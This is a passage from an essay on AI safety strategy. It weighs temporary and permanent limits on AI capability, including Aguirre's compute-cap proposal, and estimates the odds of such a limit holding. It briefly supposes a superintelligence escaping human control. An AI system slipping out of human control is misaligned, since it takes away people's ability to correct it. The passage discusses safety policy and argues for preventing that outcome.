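Carlsmith's window of useful but safe capability offers one way to avoid having to apply the limit to each new generation of AI. Developers could stop at a generation that is helpful enough and work on safety until they are ready to continue. The limit would then only have to hold temporarily, though the wait at that generation would be longer.

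### As a lasting choice

People might also decide to keep the limit permanently. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues against building AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants people to build powerful tools that stay under human control instead, and to enforce this partly with caps on computing power. His proposal limits the kinds of AI people build rather than the methods AI uses, but AI that uses only human-endorsable methods would fit well with it.

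A lasting limit doesn't require anyone to align a superintelligence, so people never have to rely on an untested solution. They could still use AI that is superhuman in scale, and would benefit from its work in medicine, security and science for as long as the limit held. The range of endorsable methods would also widen as people learned more. They could change their minds later, which may be impossible after building a superintelligence they can't control.

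Enforcement would have to work indefinitely while better algorithms made dangerous AI cheaper to build. If the chance that someone breaks the limit and causes a catastrophe is 2% a year, the limit has an 82% chance of holding for ten years but only a 36% chance of holding for 50. If people used the time to improve inspections and defenses enough to halve the yearly risk every decade, the limit would have about a 67% chance of never failing.
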